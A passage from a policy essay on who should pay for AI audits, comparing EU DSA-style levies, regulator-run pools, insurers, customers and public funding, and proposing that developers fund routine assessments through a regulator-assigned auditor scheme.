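The DSA caps the fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company with a profit of €1 billion pays at most €500,000, and one that makes a loss pays nothing. Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025) reports the companies' objection that this burdens profitable firms unfairly. The objection has merit, and it would be serious for AI, because a developer can have hundreds of millions of users and still make a loss because it spends so much on computing. A levy on AI developers would probably work better if it depended on revenue or on the amount of supervision each developer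 needs.

The fee has kept bringing in money despite the lawsuits, which is a good sign for a levy of this kind, but the lawsuits show that lawmakers should put the formula in the right legal form before they send the first invoice. The fee does not change how auditors are chosen, although it could help with that problem by funding checks on their work. Re-checking part of the audit of each of the 24 services on the Commission's list at the end of 2025, at €500,000 per service, would cost the Commission €12 million, less than the year's surplus.

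### Pools, insurers, customers and taxpayers

A levy for AI auditing need not be large. If a developer with a turnover of €10 billion paid 0.1% of it, that would raise €10 million a year, more than the €7.7 million that an organisation with 50 staff, about the size of METR, would cost at the DSA's average cost per person. Brundage and colleagues also think a small levy could greatly expand the field, but they don't recommend a particular payment model because there is little evidence about the alternatives. They wanted to see progress towards a payment model by the end of 2026.

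Someone still has to choose which auditors get the money. If an industry body ran the fund, the developers that controlled it could favour lenient auditors, as each of them might alone. A regulator could instead run the fund, assigning auditors and setting their fees as the researchers did in Gujarat. If an audit cost €60,000 to carry out, a fee of €30,000 would again tempt auditors to skip tests, while a fee of €200,000 would waste money. Auditors would also have a reason to please the regulator, and a government friendly to the industry might not want to hear about serious faults.

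Brundage and colleagues see particular promise in insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. An insurer that covered a developer's liability could choose the auditor and raise the premium after a bad report. But an insurer cares only about the losses it might have to pay for. Suppose a policy covers at most €50 million, an accident would cause €1 billion of damage, and an audit would lower the yearly probability of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. The audit would be worth €5 million a year to society but only €250,000 to the insurer.

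Insurers would have little interest in many ordinary harms either. An applicant whom the ranking tool wrongly places near the bottom will rarely find out, so she will rarely sue, and the insurer will rarely pay. Insurance might therefore suit damage that is visible, fairly frequent and easy to price, such as when an AI agent deletes a customer's files. It also works only if insurers are willing to cover AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require explicit cover from developers that sell to the state.

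Customers have good reason to want an accurate report before they buy. Credit ratings provide some supporting evidence, since the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers probably had more business at stake.

Each customer would prefer another to pay for the audit. If 200 employers used the ranking tool and an audit cost €40,000, they could split the cost at €200 each, but an employer that waited might get the result for free. Large buyers can solve this by acting together or by making an audit a condition of purchase. Customers' interests may also differ from those of the people affected. In New York, the employer is the customer and may prefer not to know about a bad ratio or not to publish it.

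Public funding removes the commercial conflict of interest. A government institute can publish a harsh report without losing a client, and it can examine a free model even if its developer has no income to tax. But politicians control the institute's budget, and a new government could cut it when the findings became inconvenient. Taxpayers would also pay to check products that private companies profit from.

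### Should developers pay for everything?

The case for making developers pay is that they create the risk, earn the profits and can do the most to lower the cost of an assessment. An auditor needs less time to assess a developer that keeps good records than one that has lost its test data, so a developer that pays for the auditor's time has a reason to keep good records. The price of the product will then include the cost of checking it, so a dangerous system that is expensive to check does not have an unfair advantage over a simple, safe one.

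The case for sharing the cost is strongest for work that helps many people. A good method for detecting bias in hiring tools is useful to every provider, regulator and job applicant, but the company that paid for it would capture only a small part of that value. If each developer pays only for its own audits, too few such methods will be developed, and too few new auditors will be trained, since they may later work for anyone. Small companies also have a reasonable claim to financial help, because much of the cost of an assessment is the same whether they have 50 customers or 2,000.

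It also does not seem right to charge a developer for every check that someone else wants to make. A newspaper that investigates a city's welfare algorithm should not be able to bill the city, and doing so would make it less independent. Public money and donations are better suited to funding such work, and to re-checking the work of auditors paid by developers.

So it seems best for developers to pay for the routine assessment of their own products and for the public to pay for most of the shared methods and training, but developers should not choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. Gujarat's permanent scheme works roughly like this. For hiring tools, each provider could pay a fixed fee based on its sales into a pool, with a lower rate for the smallest companies. The regulator would draw an auditor from a list of qualified firms for three years at a time, and pay someone else to repeat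 a fifth of the tests. Auditors of the most capable models would also need longer assignments and a legal right of access, since otherwise a developer could refuse to let them in.
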